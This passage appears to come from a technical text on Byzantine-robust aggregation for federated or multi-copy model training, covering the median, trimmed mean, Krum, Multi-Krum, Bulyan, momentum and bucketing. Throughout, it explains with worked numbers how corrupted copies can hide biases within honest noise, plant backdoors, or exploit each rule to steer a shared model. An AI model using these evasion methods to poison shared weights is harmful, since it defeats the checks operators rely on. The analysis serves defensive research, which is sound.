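They based these figures partly on cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, so 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost around $2.5 million. Engineers would have to keep the malicious code working as the app changed, and they could probably earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach more than 10 per cent of the phones, but could probably control the server as well, and an aggregation rule cannot protect against a compromised server.

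If these estimates are right, the 5 per cent in the test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues is unrealistic for phones. With 0.01 per cent malicious phones, a round of 1,000 participants would include one attacker about every ten rounds and almost never 50 at once. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran an attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent malicious participants. Accuracy fell by less than 5 per cent under clipping and did not fall under the trimmed mean.

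But these experiments covered only attacks on general accuracy, so they don't settle whether clipping stops backdoors. Wen and colleagues accept that clipping protects large systems against attacks on general accuracy, and say the disagreement remains over backdoors. Their attacker, though, contributed 50 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for someone who edits updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that deployed systems used only plain averaging, while a year later Wen and colleagues described clipping as widely adopted in industrial systems.

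The argument that attackers are rare applies less well to a company that merges its own copies. If 20 copies all take part in every round, one bad copy makes up 5 per cent of the participants each time. Shejwalkar and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which up to 100 organisations such as banks or hospitals train a model together. They consider edited updates unlikely there, because the participants have contracts and professionally maintained software. This is a reasonable argument about attackers, but it doesn't cover a copy that drifts through its ordinary work, which can happen without anyone breaking a contract.

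### The median and the trimmed mean

Clipping still counts every update in the average. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied two rules that replace the average itself. Both are coordinate-wise, which means that the server applies them to each weight separately:

- For the **median**, the server sorts the n values that the copies sent for a weight and takes the middle one. If n is even, it takes the mean of the two middle values.
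- For the **trimmed mean**, the server sorts the n values, drops a fraction β of them at each end, and averages the remaining (1 − 2β)n.

The combined update may be one that no copy sent, because the middle value for the first weight can come from one copy and the middle value for the second from another.

In the seven-copy example, the six honest updates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The server clips at 1.2, and for the trimmed mean it drops one value at each end:

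| Seventh update | Plain mean | Mean after clipping | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2.0 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| −1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 3.71 | 1.03 | 1.0 | 1.04 |

The trimmed mean is 0.96 whether the seventh update is −20 or 0.7. The server drops that update as the lowest value and 1.2 as the highest, then averages 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The bad copy's value is left out of the average, but its presence means the server keeps the lowest honest value and drops the highest. Making the bad update more extreme doesn't shift the result further. A small bias can still affect the result, though, and at 0.7 the trimmed mean is no better than the plain mean.

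The median looks perfect in the table because two honest copies happened to send exactly 1.0. If three bad copies send very low values alongside the six honest ones above, the median drops to 0.9. With five bad copies it is 0.8, the lowest honest value, and it can't fall below that while honest copies are in the majority. With six bad copies, half the total, the median is halfway between a bad value and 0.8, so the bad copies can move it by any amount.

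A rule's breakdown point is the share of bad data at which its error can become unlimited. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives it as one half for both the median and the trimmed mean. In practice, the trimmed mean can fail at a much smaller share if the server drops too few values. For example, if two copies out of eight send −20 and the server drops only one value at each end, one −20 remains and the trimmed mean is −2.5. The median avoids this problem because the server doesn't have to estimate f, the number of corrupted copies.

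### How small biases accumulate

A bias of 0.04 is small compared with an honest change of 1.0, but near convergence the honest updates mostly cancel and the bias may be all that remains. In the earlier example, the honest updates are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and their mean is zero. If a seventh copy sends any value below −0.2, the trimmed mean is −0.04.

If the copy does this in 100 rounds and nothing counteracts it, the weight moves by −4, which is 20 times the largest honest update. If honest training removes 5 per cent of the shift per round, as in the earlier rough model, the shift levels off at −0.8. The median would stay at zero in this example, again because two honest values are tied in the middle. With slightly different values, the median would move too.

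Small biases also add up across weights. Suppose a model has a million weights, and the honest values for each are scattered like the six above. A typical honest update then has a norm of about 130. If a bad copy sends −0.1 for every weight, its update has a norm of only 100, so its size would not attract attention, but it moves the trimmed mean of every weight by −0.02. The honest deviations point in many directions and largely cancel in the average, while this shift points the same way in every round. The median and the trimmed mean are computed separately for each weight, so they cannot detect a pattern across a million small deviations.

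Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks that use this kind of accumulation. In each round, the corrupted updates push the shared model away from the direction it would otherwise have taken, within the limits of the aggregation rule. They tested the attacks on four robust rules, including the median and the trimmed mean, and report substantially higher error rates in the finished models.

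### What the guarantees cover

Yin and colleagues proved how close the shared model comes to the best possible weights under each rule. Let n be the number of copies, p the number of data points each copy holds, and α = f/n the share of bad copies. After enough rounds, the distance from the best weights is at most of the order of

- α/√p + 1/√(np) for the trimmed mean
- α/√p + 1/√(np) + 1/p for the median.

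These expressions leave out constant factors, logarithms and the number of weights. For the trimmed mean, β must be at least α and not many times larger.

The term 1/√p reflects how much an honest copy's result varies because it has only p data points. Bad results within this variation are hard to tell from honest ones, so the error they cause is proportional to it and to the share of bad copies, α. The term 1/√(np) is the error that would remain without any bad copies. Yin and colleagues also proved that no method can reduce the error below these two terms, so in this setting no rule can improve on the trimmed mean except in the factors left out. The median's extra term, 1/p, matters only if each copy has fewer data points than there are copies.

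For example, with 100 copies, 10 per cent of them bad, and 10,000 data points per copy, the first two terms are both 0.001 and the median's extra term is 0.0001. With 10,000 copies and the same share of bad ones, the second term falls to 0.0001 but the first stays at 0.001. Adding more copies therefore doesn't reduce the bias unless the share of bad copies falls. More data per copy does reduce it, because the honest copies then agree more closely and the bad ones can't shift the result as far.

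The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- All honest copies draw their data independently from the same distribution.
- Each copy computes a single gradient on its data per round, while in federated averaging it takes many training steps.
- The gradients must not vary too wildly. The condition is stricter for the trimmed mean, where extreme values have to be very rare.
- The error, as a function of the weights, is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't have this shape. For them, Yin and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point where the slope is nearly flat, and the model there may be a poor one.

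They also analysed a version in which every copy trains to completion and the server takes the median of the finished weights once. This is closer to federated averaging, but the guarantee holds only for quadratic error functions.

Their own experiments on handwritten digits were small but encouraging. The bad machines trained on wrong labels, with every 0 relabelled as 9, every 1 as 8 and so on, and then followed the normal procedure. Their updates were therefore moderate in size:

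| Model and bad machines | Mean, no bad machines | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier, 2 of 40 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Small neural network, 1 of 10 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

Both rules recovered nearly all the lost accuracy for the linear classifier. For the neural network, one bad machine in ten still lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points with the trimmed mean and 6.9 with the median. The bad machines' updates were not designed to get past either rule.

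The formulas above leave out the number of weights, d, which can make the error much larger in large models. Zhu and colleagues showed that in the worst case, the error that bad copies cause under either rule is larger than the best achievable error by a factor of √d. For a network with 10 million weights, √d is about 3,200. The factor arises because small biases in the individual weights add up. Copies that exchange LoRA updates have a smaller d, but it may still be in the millions.

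Zhu and colleagues proposed rules that avoid the extra factor by looking for suspicious directions across many weights at once. The computation for the basic versions grows at least as fast as the cube of d, which makes them infeasible for millions of weights, though the researchers say faster versions are possible.

Fang and colleagues add that formulas of this kind are a poor guide to actual performance because they leave out constant factors. Errors of 1/√p and 100/√p count as the same rate. A model can therefore satisfy the guarantee and still make far more mistakes than it would have made without the attack.

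### Deviations within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) tested how much harm a group of corrupted copies can do while staying close to the others. It measured distance from the honest mean in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an honest copy's value from that mean. If honest copies are often one standard deviation from the mean, an outlier test cannot reject a corrupted copy for being equally far away.

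Baruch and colleagues first checked whether such small shifts matter. They trained an image classifier with about a million weights on CIFAR-10 and shifted the weights that every copy returned in each round. The model's best accuracy was 59.6 per cent without the shift, 28.4 per cent with a shift of half a standard deviation, and 17.5 per cent with a shift of one and a half. On handwritten digits, the same shifts reduced accuracy from 96.1 per cent to 89.0 and 77.8 per cent. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the difficulty of the task, because honest copies disagree more on a hard task and one standard deviation is therefore a larger change.

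In the main CIFAR-10 test, 20 per cent of the copies coordinated to shift their updates by one standard deviation. The model lost 28 per cent of its normal accuracy under plain averaging, and 45 per cent under a variant of the trimmed mean in which the server keeps the values nearest the median. In a plain average, a fifth of the copies shifting by one standard deviation moves the result by only 0.2 standard deviations. The trimmed mean is meant to resist corrupted updates, but it did worse because it discards uncorrupted values far from the median, so the corrupted values that remain make up a larger share of the average. Baruch and colleagues did not test the plain median.

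They found the same effect for a backdoor triggered by a fixed pixel pattern, with 24 per cent of the copies corrupted. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 7.3 per cent of the time under plain averaging and 80.7 per cent under the trimmed mean. On handwritten digits, the figures were 36.9 and 100 per cent. But plain averaging is not safer in general. With larger deviations, the backdoor in the handwritten digits also worked every time under plain averaging, and a single copy can still take over an average if the size of its update isn't limited.

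In these experiments all copies drew their data from the same source, as the guarantees assume. The main difference from the setting of Shejwalkar and colleagues is the number of bad copies. An attacker could hardly control a fifth of all phones, but a fifth of a company's copies could plausibly drift in the same direction under a shared flawed reward. Their updates would probably fall within the spread of honest updates without anyone calculating how to keep them there.

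### The cost without an attack

Robust rules also discard information from honest participants in every round, which makes the model less accurate even without an attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word-prediction model with the median and no malicious participants. Its final accuracy was 16.2 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent under averaging, so it made about a sixth fewer correct predictions.

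Part of the loss probably comes from uncommon words, because participants change only the embeddings of words they use. If fewer than half of the participants in a round use a word, most of the updates to its embedding are zero, and so is the median. The embedding then stays the same in that round, even if everyone who used the word sent the same update. Averaging would have applied a smaller version of that update.

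The loss in accuracy depends on the task and the rule. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 participants holding different data and no attack, the median reached 84.2 per cent accuracy, while plain averaging, clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6 per cent. The trimmed mean takes more computation than clipping because the server has to sort the values for every weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this too much computation for large deployments, where up to 5,000 phones may take part in a round. A company with a few dozen copies could handle it much more easily.

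## Krum and Multi-Krum

The median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately, so they miss patterns that run across many weights. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that compares whole updates with one another. The server finds the update with the closest neighbours, applies it to the shared model and discards the rest.

### Why the smallest total distance fails

The distance between two updates is the norm of their difference. A simple rule would add up the squared distances from each update to all the others and pick the update with the smallest total. This works against one bad copy, because an update far from the others has a large total, but two bad copies working together can defeat it.

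If the server picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others, two bad copies can control its choice, because the point that minimizes this total is always the mean. One bad copy sends an extreme value to shift the mean, and the other sends the new mean. Suppose the six honest updates from the earlier example, which add up to 6, arrive with two bad ones, −20 and −2. The mean of all eight is (6 − 20 − 2)/8 = −2, which is what the second bad copy sent. Its total squared distance is 378, while the smallest total for an honest update is 441, so the server picks −2. The pair can make the server pick any other number U if one copy sends U and the other sends 7U − 6. For U = −100, the other copy sends −706.

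Blanchard and colleagues also considered a safer rule, in which the server checks every possible group of n − f updates and uses the most tightly packed one. They rejected it because the number of groups grows too fast, reaching about 17 trillion with 100 copies and f = 10. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) later showed that, by its measure of robustness, averaging the tightest group comes within a factor of two of the best any rule can achieve. A company with 20 copies and f = 2 would have only 190 groups to check, so the computation may be manageable for a small fleet.

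### How Krum scores the updates

Krum leaves out the distances to faraway updates, so a helper can no longer drag the result. The server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others. This sum is the update's score.
3. It selects the update with the lowest score. If there is a tie, it takes the copy with the smallest number.

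In the seven-copy example with f = 1, each score covers the four nearest neighbours:

| Update | Squared distances to the four nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (two copies) | 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.18 |
| −20 | 432.64, 436.81, 441, 441 | about 1,751 |

The server selects 1.0. Krum also withstands the two colluding copies. With eight copies and f = 2, each update again has four neighbours. The update at −2 scores about 34 because its nearest neighbours are honest updates roughly 3 away, while the honest updates at 1.0 still score 0.06. The helper at −20 has no effect because it is not among the four nearest neighbours of any other update.

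Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so it tolerates at most 2 bad copies out of 7, 8 out of 20 or 48 out of 100. Under this condition, the neighbours used to score a bad copy always include at least one honest copy. If the bad copies' updates cluster far from the honest ones, each bad copy's score therefore still includes at least one large distance.

Krum takes on the order of n²(d + log n) steps, where n is the number of copies and d is the number of weights, so the computation grows in proportion to model size but with the square of the number of copies. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested ten participants and a network of about 10,000 weights, and measured 7 milliseconds per round for Krum and 406 for the trimmed mean. The gap probably depends a good deal on how they programmed each rule.

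### What Krum guarantees

Blanchard and colleagues defined a property called (α, f)-resilience and proved that Krum has it under certain conditions. In their setting, each honest copy sends a gradient from one training step. These gradients are independent random estimates of the true gradient g and are correct on average. The f bad copies have access to all the honest gradients and may send anything.

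Let G stand for one honest gradient, F for the rule's output and E for an average over the random choice of data. Let α be an angle of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees. The rule is (α, f)-resilient if, whichever f copies are bad,

- ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0, and
- for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is no larger than some fixed combination of the corresponding averages for G.

The angle brackets denote the scalar product, which is positive when the angle between two vectors is less than 90 degrees. The first condition therefore means that the output points, on average, toward the true gradient. The second prevents the output from occasionally being very large when the honest gradients are not.

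Krum meets both conditions if 2f + 2 < n and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where σ is the typical deviation of an honest gradient from g in a single weight, and

η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

The left side of the inequality divided by ‖g‖ gives sin α, so more noise means a wider possible angle.

The hardest case in the proof is when Krum selects a bad update. That update's score must be no higher than any honest update's score. Each honest update has n − f − 2 neighbours, which leaves f + 1 other updates, of which at most f are bad. At least one of those others is therefore honest, and it lies farther from the honest update being scored than any of that update's neighbours, including bad ones. The distances between honest updates therefore limit every honest score and the selected bad update's score, so Krum can select a bad update only if it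 is close to the honest ones.

### Honest noise in large models

The product √d · σ is the length of the noise in an honest copy's update, measured across all the weights. For seven copies, one of them bad, η is about 4.2, so the gradient must be more than four times as long as the noise. For 100 copies, 10 of them bad, η is about 21.

This condition is hard to satisfy in a large model because every weight adds noise, even if it contributes nothing to the gradient. With a billion weights, √d is about 31,600. If the gradient is equally strong in every weight, its length also grows with √d, and in the seven-copy case the gradient in each weight must be more than 4.2 times the noise there. But if only a million weights carry the gradient, it must be more than about 134 times the noise in each of them, to make up for the noise in the rest.

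Larger batches reduce the noise, but only in proportion to the square root of their size. If the noise from one batch is ten times as long as the gradient, seven copies would need batches 1,800 times as large to meet the condition.

Near convergence, the condition fails for models of any size because the true gradient shrinks toward zero and the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this, and prove only that training reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most η · √d · σ. Inside that region, bad copies can use the noise to bias the server's choice. A model already in use is probably in such a region for its ordinary tasks.

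Farhadkhani and colleagues say that real training often violates this kind of noise assumption, and they cite the attack by Baruch and colleagues, which hides within the honest spread, as an example of what follows. Their remedy is momentum, where each copy sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · g(t).

Here g(t) is the copy's new gradient and β sets how much of the past the running average keeps. If the noise is independent from step to step, β = 0.99 eventually reduces it to about 7 per cent of its original size. The honest copies' averages then move closer together, so bad copies can't deviate as far without being detected. But a running average lags behind the current gradient, so β has to balance the error from noise against the error from lag.

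Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, with momentum, a slightly modified Krum and five other rules converge whenever fewer than half the copies are bad. The proof requires the noise to have some limit, but that limit can be any size relative to the gradient. In a CIFAR-10 test with 25 copies, 5 of them bad, and β set to 0.99, all the rules they had proved robust came close to the accuracy reached without an attack, under each of four attacks. Without momentum, some of the attacks did serious damage. But every honest copy drew its data from the same source, and the proof covers only copies that send an average after each training step. In federated averaging, copies train for many steps between merges.

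### A large change in a single weight

Krum can select an update that is at a normal distance from the others but far off in a few weights. Suppose the honest updates vary independently by σ in each of d weights. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ², because both contain noise. An update equal to the honest mean contains no noise, so its squared distance to each honest update is only about dσ².

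A bad copy that can estimate the honest mean can submit that mean with one weight changed by √d · σ. The change raises its squared distance to the honest updates from dσ² to 2dσ², the same as between two honest updates. In a model with a million weights, the change is 1,000 times the usual spread in that weight. With a billion weights, it is about 31,600 times.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) drew attention to this problem in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. The first two had helped develop Krum. They argue that a proof of convergence is not enough for neural networks, whose error has many low points of very different quality. A large push in one weight can move the model toward a poor low point, where training then settles. In their tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, an attack of this kind was effective against the robust rules of the time.

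The Bulyan rule combines Krum with a step that treats each weight separately. As *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes it, the server uses Krum repeatedly to shortlist n − 2f − 2 updates. For each weight, it then averages the n − 4f − 2 shortlisted values closest to their median. With 100 copies and f = 10, the server shortlists 78 updates and averages 58 values per weight.

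The shortlist excludes updates that are far from the others overall. It may still contain up to f bad updates, but most are honest, so the median of each weight lies within the honest range and the server leaves out a value 1,000 times the usual spread. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this reduces how far a bad copy can shift any one weight from roughly the length of the whole honest noise to that length divided by √d, which is about the ordinary spread in a single weight. In their tests, Bulyan trained about as well as averaging only the honest updates, although it needed larger batches.

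Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it can tolerate 4 corrupted copies out of 20, compared with 8 for Krum. When built on Krum, it also needs the noise in honest updates to be as low as Krum requires. It does not stop small shifts in many weights, since each shift can fall within the normal spread of honest updates.

### When the corrupted update is in the centre

Given seven updates, Krum adds one to the shared model at full size and discards the other six. If the selected update is corrupted, every copy receives all of it, whereas plain averaging would have reduced it to one seventh of its size.

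The lack of noise at the centre makes this easier than it sounds. Take the earlier example of a million weights near convergence, where the six honest values for each weight are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, distributed at random among the copies. The bad copy sends −0.1 for every weight. Its squared distance to an honest update is about 26,700, while two honest updates are about 40,000 apart. It scores about 107,000 and the honest copies about 147,000, so Krum selects it. The results for one round are:

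| Rule | Shift in every weight |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | about −0.014 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.02 |
| Krum | −0.1 |

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same effect to install a backdoor. As training converges, honest participants' models scatter around the current shared model, so a model very close to it tends to have the lowest score. The attacker trains a backdoored model that stays close to the shared one and submits it from every participant it controls. The attacker doesn't need to enlarge the update, because the server no longer scales it down.

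The test ran for a single round with 1,000 participants training a word-prediction network. The honest updates were very noisy and widely scattered, and the attacker's model landed in the densest part of the distribution. An attacker controlling only a tiny fraction of the participants had a high probability of having its model chosen as the next shared model. The network was small, but the advantage of a central position should grow with the number of weights, because random distances between honest updates then vary less relative to their size.

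A copy that has drifted through ordinary work produces an update that is not crafted to sit near the centre and is as noisy as the others. If the drift is small compared with that noise, Krum should select this copy about as often as any other, in one round out of seven. Over many rounds, its average pull would then be similar to its pull under plain averaging, but it would come in occasional full-size steps. A larger drift raises the copy's score and makes Krum less likely to select it. But if most copies drift the same way, they form the dense group, and Krum will usually select one of them.

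### Multi-Krum

Selecting one update also discards the information in the other honest updates. When few copies are bad, the error limit that Farhadkhani and colleagues derived for the trimmed mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of copies, n, grows, because averaging cancels noise. Their limit for the modified Krum grows in proportion to √n. These are limits on the error rather than measurements, but adding copies can't help much if the server uses only one copy's update.

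Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Krum is the case m = 1. A common choice is m = n − f, which leaves out one update for each possible bad copy. In the seven-copy example with m = 6, the server drops −20 and averages the other six, so the result is exactly 1.0. A bad copy's update has to be close to the others to affect the result. If the bad copy sends 0.75, the update at 1.2 has the highest score, so the server drops that one and the result is 0.925.

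Multi-Krum averages the m updates it selects, so a bad update among them contributes 1/m of its size. In the example with a million weights, the bad update of −0.1 per weight still has the lowest score, but Multi-Krum with m = 6 shifts each weight by only about −0.017. This is close to the shift under plain averaging and a sixth of the shift under Krum.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues nevertheless consider Multi-Krum similarly vulnerable to backdoors. The attacker again has to enlarge its update to make up for the averaging, which moves the update away from the others. The attacker can limit this by penalizing distance from the shared model during training, which favors backdoors that need only a small change.

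Tripathi and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10 with ten participants per round, whose data differed sharply. Without any attack, the model's accuracy, averaged over all of training, was 26.8 per cent with Krum, 39.0 with Bulyan, 51.7 with Multi-Krum and 55.2 with the trimmed mean. Krum does especially badly on such uneven data because it can adopt the update of a participant that has seen only a few of the ten classes.

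### The 2026 bounds for Multi-Krum

For years, engineers used Multi-Krum without a full proof that it was robust. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a version in which the server selects an update with Krum, removes it, recomputes the scores and repeats this m times. They left open whether the version described above, which needs less computation because it computes the scores only once, is also robust.

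Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved that Multi-Krum is robust and described their proof as the first. That claim needs some qualification, because Farhadkhani and colleagues had already analyzed a modified version in 2022. But the 2026 work gives limits for the usual version and shows how they depend on m.

They measure robustness with a coefficient κ*. For a rule F and updates x₁, …, xₙ,

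κ*(F) = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / ( (1/|S|) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² ).

S is a group of n − f updates that might be the honest ones, x̄_S is their mean, and the sum runs over the updates in S. The numerator is the squared error of the rule's output. The denominator is the variance of the honest updates, or their average squared distance from their mean. "Sup" is the largest value the fraction can approach over all possible updates and choices of S.

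κ* is the worst possible squared error divided by the honest variance. If κ* is 4, the output can be up to twice as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update. Plain averaging has an infinite κ*. No rule can have a κ* below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 when 10 of 100 copies are bad.

Bareilles and colleagues did not find the exact coefficient for either rule, but they proved that it lies between two limits:

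| | Krum | Multi-Krum with m = n − f |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) for even n, (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1) for odd n | 4f/(n − 2f), if n > 3f |
| Upper limit | (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f) | the smaller of Krum's upper limit and (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))² / (n − 2f) |
| 100 copies, 10 bad | 1.20 to 6.56 | 0.50 to 2.62 |
| 7 copies, 1 bad | 1.00 to 6.99 | 0.80 to 3.29 |

With 100 copies and 10 bad ones, Multi-Krum's output is therefore never farther from the honest mean than about 1.6 times the typical honest distance (the square root of 2.62). The proven limit for Krum is 2.6 times that distance. Because the two ranges overlap, these limits are not enough to establish that Multi-Krum has the smaller coefficient, but they are consistent with its better results in practice.

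The lower limit for Multi-Krum comes from a simple case. Of 100 copies, 80 honest ones send 0, 10 honest ones with unusual data send −1, and 10 bad ones send slightly less than 1. The bad updates are slightly closer to the large group at 0 than the honest updates at −1 are, so the server drops those honest updates and keeps all the bad ones. The honest updates average about −0.11, but the server's output is about +0.11.

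The best value of m is also still unknown. The upper limit falls as m grows and is lowest at m = n − f. When the share of bad copies is very small, it starts to fall once m exceeds about 17 per cent of n. But the lower limit that Bareilles and colleagues found is smaller for m up to n − 2f, so averaging somewhat fewer updates could be safer in the worst case.

κ* measures total distance, so the problem that El Mhamdi and colleagues found remains. In a model with a million weights and independent noise, 1.6 times the typical honest distance is about 1,600 times the usual spread in one weight, and the limit allows all of that error to fall on a single weight. A small κ* also doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a change within the honest spread can install one.

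## When honest copies learn different things

The guarantees for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum limit the error to a multiple of the spread of the honest updates. They are most useful when honest copies send nearly the same update, because a corrupted copy then has little room to deviate unnoticed. But a company that trains a model on its copies' work will usually have given those copies different tasks. A copy that prepares tax returns and one that debugs software may pull the shared weights in different directions without either being wrong.

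Honest updates differ for two reasons. One is noise, which comes from the random choice of examples in each batch and shrinks as batches get larger. The other is heterogeneity, which comes from differences between the copies' data and remains however large the batches are. Researchers usually assume a limit G² on it:

(1/|H|) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G².

H is the set of honest copies, gᵢ is the gradient that copy i would compute on all its data, and ḡ is the mean of gᵢ over the honest copies. G² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest copy's gradient and ḡ.

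### Errors without any bad copies

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that some robust aggregation rules can fail even when every copy is honest and draws on the same data. In their simplest example, an odd number of copies each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct result is the expected value, 0, but the median and Krum can only return +1 or −1, however many copies there are.

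The same thing happens with a single skewed group. In another example, every update is at least 1, most are only slightly larger, and a few are much larger (the probability density is 3/x⁴). The mean is 1.5, but the median is about 1.26 because it doesn't depend on how large the rare updates are. At the best weights, honest updates should average zero, but with this skew their median would be about −0.24. A server using the median would therefore keep moving the weight away from its best value.

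They also trained a network on handwritten digits in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and so on. Each of 16 copies used one image at a time. With Krum, the median or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates), the network learned only the two most common digits, so it reached only about 75 per cent accuracy, which is those digits' combined share of the images.

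The trimmed mean did not have this ceiling, and neither did centered clipping, a rule that the three researchers proposed. In centered clipping, the server limits how far each update may lie from the previous round's result and then averages them all, so rare updates still affect the result. The proof covers up to 10 per cent bad copies, but its error bound is very loose. At 10 per cent, it allows a squared error 400 times the average squared distance between honest updates, so the evidence for centered clipping comes mainly from experiments.

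### What momentum can and cannot fix

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that a rule that uses only the current round's updates cannot guarantee reaching the best weights when some copies are bad. Bad copies can hide a small push within the noise and repeat it every round, as in the attack by Baruch and colleagues. This leaves an error of order δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of bad copies, σ² is the variance of the noise and μ measures how steeply the error rises around its lowest point.

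Their remedy is momentum, a running average of each copy's gradients, which Farhadkhani and colleagues later combined with Krum. Averaging shrinks the noise, but a push that a copy repeats every round keeps its full size. With β = 0.99, a push of one standard deviation ends up about 14 of the new, smaller standard deviations from the honest average, so a robust rule can easily exclude it. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 copies, of which 5 were bad in most attacks, momentum generally improved all the rules.

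This works only if the same copies are bad throughout. If different copies can be bad in each round, the limit on single-round rules applies to every method. Momentum should therefore work better for a company whose copies all take part in every round than for a phone network where each device rarely takes part.

Momentum does not reduce heterogeneity. A copy with unusual work differs from the others in the same direction every round, so its running average preserves the difference, just as it preserves an attacker's push. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) gives a formal example with two honest copies, using a rule that meets the usual definition of robustness but makes training equivalent to minimizing a slightly different error function. As a result, training settles at the wrong point with or without momentum.

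Experiments support this. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) compared several methods on copies that had different data, with up to 40 per cent of the copies bad. Two methods that use momentum on each copy lost much of their accuracy under an attack designed to exploit the differences in data. The paper's own method, which uses another form of momentum, came first or second in every setting. It beat the next best method under that attack by 13.8 percentage points with 20 per cent bad copies and 10.2 points with 30 per cent.

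### Copying an honest copy

When copies draw on the same data, larger batches make their updates more alike. Larger batches do not help in the harder case where each copy has different data, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) examined in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. They again used handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and 20 honest copies. All the rules reached about 98 or 99 per cent accuracy when every copy had the same mixture of digits, but accuracy with the median fell to 80 per cent when different copies had different digits.

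They also designed an attack, called mimic, in which all the bad copies send exactly what one honest copy sends. The server cannot filter out these updates without also rejecting the honest copy's update. For example, if three honest copies send +1 and three send −1, their mean is 0. A seventh copy that repeats +1 raises the mean to only 0.14 but the median to 1.

The same arithmetic applies without an attacker. If a company assigns several extra copies to the same job, their updates may be nearly identical, and a median can then favour that job at the expense of other jobs.

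### Bucketing

Bucketing, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, makes the updates more alike before the robust rule sees them:

1. The server puts the n updates in random order.
2. It divides them into groups of s.
3. It averages the updates in each group.
4. It applies the robust rule to the group averages.

In the example where copies send +1 or −1, groups of two average to −1, 0 or +1, and about half of them average to 0. With many groups, the median is almost always 0, which is correct. In general, averaging in groups of s copies divides the squared distance between honest inputs by s. The random order changes every round, so the rule does not keep excluding the same copies.

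The disadvantage is that one bad copy can spoil a whole group. If 2 of 20 copies are bad and each group has two copies, up to 2 of the 10 groups are bad, so the bad share can double from 10 to 20 per cent. The server has to keep the group size s small enough that the rule can still tolerate the bad groups. The proof for Krum with bucketing allows fewer than a quarter of the groups to be bad, and the proof for the median allows fewer than half.

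Karimireddy and colleagues tested groups of two on copies with different data. The first two columns of results come from the test without bad copies, and the last two from a test with balanced digits in which 5 of 25 copies carried out the mimic attack:

| Rule | No bad copies | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
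| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped every rule that had done badly, but even then none did clearly better than plain averaging. Mimic can only give one honest copy too much weight, which does little harm to an average. Plain averaging would still fail against a copy that sends a very large update.

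### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaced the random groups with groups of similar updates. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including the update itself. It then applies the median, Krum or another robust rule to the n averages.

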